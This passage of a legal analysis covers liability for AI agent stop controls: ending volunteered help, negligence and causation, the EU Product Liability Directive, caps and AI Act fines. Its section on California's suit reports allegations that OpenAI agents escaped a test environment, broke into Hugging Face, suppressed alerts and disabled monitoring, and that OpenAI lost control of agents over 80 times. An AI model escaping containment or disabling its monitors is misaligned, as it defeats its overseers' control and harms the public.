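4. Offer a substitute and test it. The best one is a stop control that customers can use themselves. A customer who can't manage that could have its agent switched off automatically at 5 p.m.
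5. Keep a record of who received the notice, who replied, and whether each customer's own stop worked in the test. The firm should phone anyone who hasn't replied before the date arrives.

The old number should stay connected for some months and play a recording that begins with the most urgent fact: "Nobody can stop your agent from this number at night. Use the stop button in your account now." A phone that just rings is the worst option because the caller keeps waiting.

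After the end date in its notice, the firm must actually stop answering the line. If an engineer still answers twice a week out of kindness, some customers will conclude that the line still works, and the firm may have to give a new notice. If the firm has to end the service suddenly, say because both engineers have resigned, it should tell customers the same day and switch off the most dangerous agents at night until those customers have made other arrangements.

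### Do such duties discourage help?

A serious objection is that this duty could discourage operators from helping at all. A firm that answered night calls for a year might face a claim from the injured worker that it would have avoided, on this ground, by never answering. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise an operator not to begin. Uncertainty about who may rely on the help strengthens the objection, since even the judges who agreed on the result in *Erie* disagreed about who was entitled to rely on the watchman.

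The law doesn't require volunteers to continue forever, which weakens the objection. When the firm stopped, it had to write to 60 customers and give them time to make other arrangements, which costs far less than a night shift. It could also have limited the undertaking at the start by telling customers that engineers would answer only if they were free and that nobody should count on it. Customers with dangerous machines would then have kept their own technicians. The duty is harder on someone who helps the general public, such as a volunteer who maintains free agent software and answers strangers' calls for help, because they can't write to everyone who might be relying on them.

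American evidence law already partly addresses this worry. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault. The court may still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. California's rule is narrower, because the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict product liability, one of the claims in *Raine*.

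After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers offering "immediate steps" in response to what it had learned. In the federal cases, Rule 407 should keep the claimants from using any resulting safety measures to prove that OpenAI had been careless beforehand. The rule doesn't cover Altman's apology, because it applies to measures and not to statements of regret.

Rule 407 doesn't protect a company that later drops the improvement. If OpenAI starts referring more threats to the Canadian police, and the police stop looking for such threats themselves as a result, ending the referrals without notice would put the public in much the same position as the travellers at the Cleveland crossing.

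## Liability when a control is missing, fails or is not used

An operator that never volunteered any help may still have to pay for harm that a proper stop control would have prevented. Suppose a warehouse robot drives into a visiting delivery driver and breaks the driver's leg. Perhaps the aisle had no stop button. Perhaps someone pressed a button and the robot kept going, or a supervisor had a working button and didn't press it. The injury is the same each time, but the driver needs different evidence and may sue different companies. (In most US states, an injured employee would get workers' compensation and could not sue the employer for negligence, though the employee could still sue the robot's manufacturer.)

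### What the injured driver has to prove

If a warehouse robot has no stop button, a driver who sues over an accident with it must show that a reasonable warehouse company would have had one and that somebody would have pressed it in time. The driver could sue the company for running the robot without a button and the manufacturer for designing it without one. The company would probably answer that other warehouses also run robots without one, or that the accident happened too fast for a button to help.

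If the shutdown button failed, the operator can hardly argue that none was needed, because it had provided one. But a button can fail despite reasonable care, so the driver has to find out why it failed. A design fault suggests that the manufacturer is liable, while a battery left flat for months suggests that the operator is. The operator's best defence is that the button recently passed a test under realistic conditions. The driver would normally sue both companies and let each blame the other.

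If the button worked but nobody pressed it, the driver must show that the supervisor saw the danger, or should have, and that a reasonable supervisor would have acted. An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the driver would sue the company. The company might reply that the supervisor had only two seconds to react. It might also argue that the robot often swerved harmlessly, but that would suggest the company had tolerated a known fault.

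A manufacturer may be partly liable even when a person could have stopped the machine. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a woman beside it. The brake pedal worked, but in August 2025 a Miami jury still put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on the driver. Tesla said it would appeal.

### How courts set reasonable care

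A court first looks for a relevant statute. In many US states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of accident. English courts more often treat the breach as evidence of negligence. An operator that obeyed the statute can still be liable, because courts usually treat statutory requirements as a minimum.

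Voluntary standards are also evidence, so an operator whose emergency stop does not follow ISO 13850 will have to explain why. Htin would go further and treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial proof of reasonable care. He cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow the NIST framework. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so its protection doesn't automatically apply to an injured person's claim.

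Following industry custom doesn't prove that an operator took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied one. The court held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. An operator therefore can't justify the lack of a stop control just by showing that several rival agents have no documented one.

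Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that decision, later gave a formula for weighing cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so *P* should be the reduction.

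Suppose the warehouse faces a 2% chance each year of a serious injury that would cost €400,000. Stop buttons in every aisle would lower that chance to 0.5% if someone tests them monthly. Without tests, the buttons would prevent only half as much harm.

| Precaution | Cost a year | Harm prevented a year | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop buttons, with tests | €3,600 | 1.5% × €400,000 = €6,000 | Yes |
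| The monthly tests alone | €600 | Half of €6,000 = €3,000 | Yes |
| A full-time guard who would prevent every remaining injury | €60,000 | 0.5% × €400,000 = €2,000 | No |

The formula also applies to the decision to shut a system down. As with the invoice agent, a slight suspicion is enough reason to stop the system if stopping it by mistake would do little harm.

Courts seldom do this arithmetic openly, and one warehouse can't measure a risk as low as one injury in 50 years. More fundamentally, Htin argues that *B* sometimes has no meaningful value. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, no amount of effort lets a doctor check its output. He expects courts to rely on hindsight instead and infer carelessness from the accident. This is a good objection to using the formula for overrides of individual results, but it matters much less for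 a stop button, which has a price and can be tested.

### Would the stop have prevented this harm?

In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol* (1962), a steelworker whose employer had provided no safety belt fell to his death. The claim failed on causation because the evidence showed that he would not have worn one. An operator that provided no stop button could similarly argue that nobody would have pressed it. But evidence that staff ignored the last ten alarms would also help the claimant prove bad training or supervision.

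Many of these disputes depend on timestamps. Suppose the log shows that the robot left its lane at 10:14:00, in full view of the supervisor, and hit the driver seven seconds later. The company has run 20 similar drills. If the robot stopped within seven seconds in 14 of them, a stop would probably have prevented the injury, and the driver can recover in full. If it did so in only eight, the chance that a stop would have prevented the injury is 40%, and the claim for the broken leg generally fails. The driver could still claim for any extra injury if the robot kept pushing for another 40 seconds, much as the boy in the Indiana escalator case could.

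Good drill results can therefore hurt an operator whose supervisor failed to press the button, because they show that pressing it would have worked. Poor results help the operator dispute causation but suggest that it knew its arrangement was inadequate. The driver can also choose which missing precaution to base the claim on. If no person could have reacted in time, the better claim is that the robot should have had an automatic limit.

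An operator with no records may be worse off than one with unfavorable records, because a court might make it prove that its breach did not cause the harm. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The same reasoning might apply to an operator that should have had an overseer or kept logs.

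### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), names software as a product and lets a person injured by defective software claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. It also covers cloud services, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier ones. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

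Only natural persons can claim compensation, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for things in professional use. The delivery driver's leg injury is covered, but money that the invoice agent sends to the wrong account is not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. This could matter for remote stop controls and other products sold specifically to halt AI agents.

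The manufacturer's responsibility continues after the sale. Under the directive, it is treated as controlling a product for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. It normally has a defence if the defect arose after the product reached the market, but not if the cause is software within its control or a missing safety update. If an update breaks the robot's remote stop, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by proving that the stop worked when the robot left the factory. The warehouse supervisor's failure to press a button doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the driver either.

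The directive still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but makes this easier. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, in Germany this may include testing materials, design records, monitoring data and even documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose.

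A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A robot without the stop control that EU machinery law requires would probably break such a rule. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. The court must also presume defect, causation or both if technical difficulty makes them excessively hard for the claimant to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions, and good test records are an obvious way to do so.

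Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In general, they cannot sue more than ten years after the product reached the market. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is therefore far too short for a company that may want to use them in its defence.

### When the operator counts as a manufacturer

An operator that buys a robot and uses it as intended is not a manufacturer. An operator becomes one if it develops a product for its own use, has one made for it, or puts its name on a product as the maker. It also takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where no product safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance,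 purpose or type in an unforeseen way and also creates or increases a hazard.

A warehouse that connects its robots to an AI agent built in-house could meet that test, but changing a label on the dashboard would not. A business that trains an AI system on its own data could also meet it, according to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*.

If the operator is not a manufacturer, the driver has to bring a negligence claim under national law. The EU had planned a separate directive to make such claims easier for harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

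An operator may have to hand over its records even if nobody has sued it. Germany's new act lets courts order disclosure from third parties, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a third party refuses, the court may impose penalties but does not presume a defect. The driver could use this rule to get the warehouse's logs for a case against the robot's manufacturer, and might find grounds in them to sue the warehouse as well.

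Many countries will miss the December 9 deadline for putting the directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished by November 3, with 12 under way and 13 reporting no significant progress. The count omits Germany, which had published its act a week earlier. Ireland had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does, so claimants in late countries may have to rely on the old law. Courts must read that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

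The rules will also differ slightly between countries. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test of technical difficulty, which should help claimants there. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 14, 2027 on treating software and AI systems as products, but the law has not changed yet.

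### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the suit the first by a state over such attacks. OpenAI developed the models and ran the agents, so it was both supplier and operator.

According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment. If staff missed the signs, the failure was in monitoring and a faster stop control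 would not have helped, but if they ignored the signs, they failed to stop agents they could have stopped.

Other evidence points to both poor monitoring and failed controls. OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In an ordinary negligence case, a company's failure to follow its own researchers' advice would be strong evidence of carelessness.

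The state, however, is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. The unfair competition claim rests partly on OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about safety. The state wants court orders, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 losses each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state may count violations differently, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

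OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The court rejected a similar defence from the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, and OpenAI's may also fail if adequate monitoring was available. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case the day after the filing. A private suit more directly raises the question of a control that nobody used. A woman identified as Doe says she reported a ChatGPT user who was stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She would have to show that restricting his account would have prevented harm, and OpenAI might answer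 that he could have opened another one.

In the week of Bonta's suit, a panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended requiring developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to CalMatters. If the state enacts this requirement, future claimants in California may be able to cite it.

### Can people be liable for failing at an impossible task?

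Htin argues that a regulator who orders people to do something they can't do reliably is in effect ordering them to break the law. An overseer will eventually miss an error and become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an overseer to catch every error. Negligence law also compares an overseer with a reasonable person in the same role. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, so approving one is weak evidence of individual carelessness.

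The same figure also counts against the clerk's employer, because an operator that knows most people miss such commands and still relies on a clerk as its only protection may well be careless. Liability then falls on the party that could have added an automatic limit or reduced the workload, which seems right. Htin's argument is stronger against rules that require constant human monitoring, such as a California proposal he cites for AI in critical infrastructure. It is also a fair warning about hindsight, since the one bad payment among 240 looks easy to spot after an accident.

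His own solution is to judge the operator by how it designs the overseer's job and trains people for failures. He cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots didn't notice uneven engine thrust for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Under this approach, an operator that never rehearses such failures would be negligent.

He would also presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can document that it followed a recognised risk process. Victims would not have to explain how a neural network works, but a developer with good documentation might rebut the presumption even if its shutdown control was poor.

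### Liability caps

Contracts commonly cap what a supplier will pay a business customer, often at the fees from the previous twelve months. Suppose the warehouse company pays €24,000 a year for the software that controls its robots. The software's stop command fails through the supplier's fault, and the company has to pay the driver €150,000. With a cap at one year's fees, the company can recover €24,000 from the supplier and must bear the other €126,000.

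The cap doesn't bind the driver, who never signed the contract. Under Article 15 of the new directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit what a liable manufacturer owes an injured person. The driver could claim the full amount from the supplier if its software was defective. The warehouse should still check whether it has promised to reimburse the supplier for such claims, because that promise could shift the loss back to the warehouse.

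Courts don't enforce every liability cap. In England, a business can't limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a cap on other losses from negligence must generally be reasonable. In California, a cap can't protect a company that injures someone wilfully. A supplier that knew its stop command was broken and said nothing would have more trouble relying on a cap than one that made an honest mistake.

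### Fines under the AI Act

Regulators can fine an operator even if nobody is hurt. Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for breaching the operator's duties in Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider whose high-risk system can't be overridden or stopped as Article 14 requires. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A small company with a turnover of €40 million would risk a fine of up to €1.2 million, and a group with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million.

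Giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1%, so an operator that gives them an invented test record after an accident could face a second fine. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

Authorities can't fine operators for breaking the high-risk duties until those duties take effect, in December 2027 at the earliest. When setting a fine, an authority must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what the operator did to reduce the harm. An operator that stopped its system within minutes and reported the problem should pay less than one that kept it running over the weekend. The injured driver receives none of the fine but could cite the authority's findings in a claim for damages.
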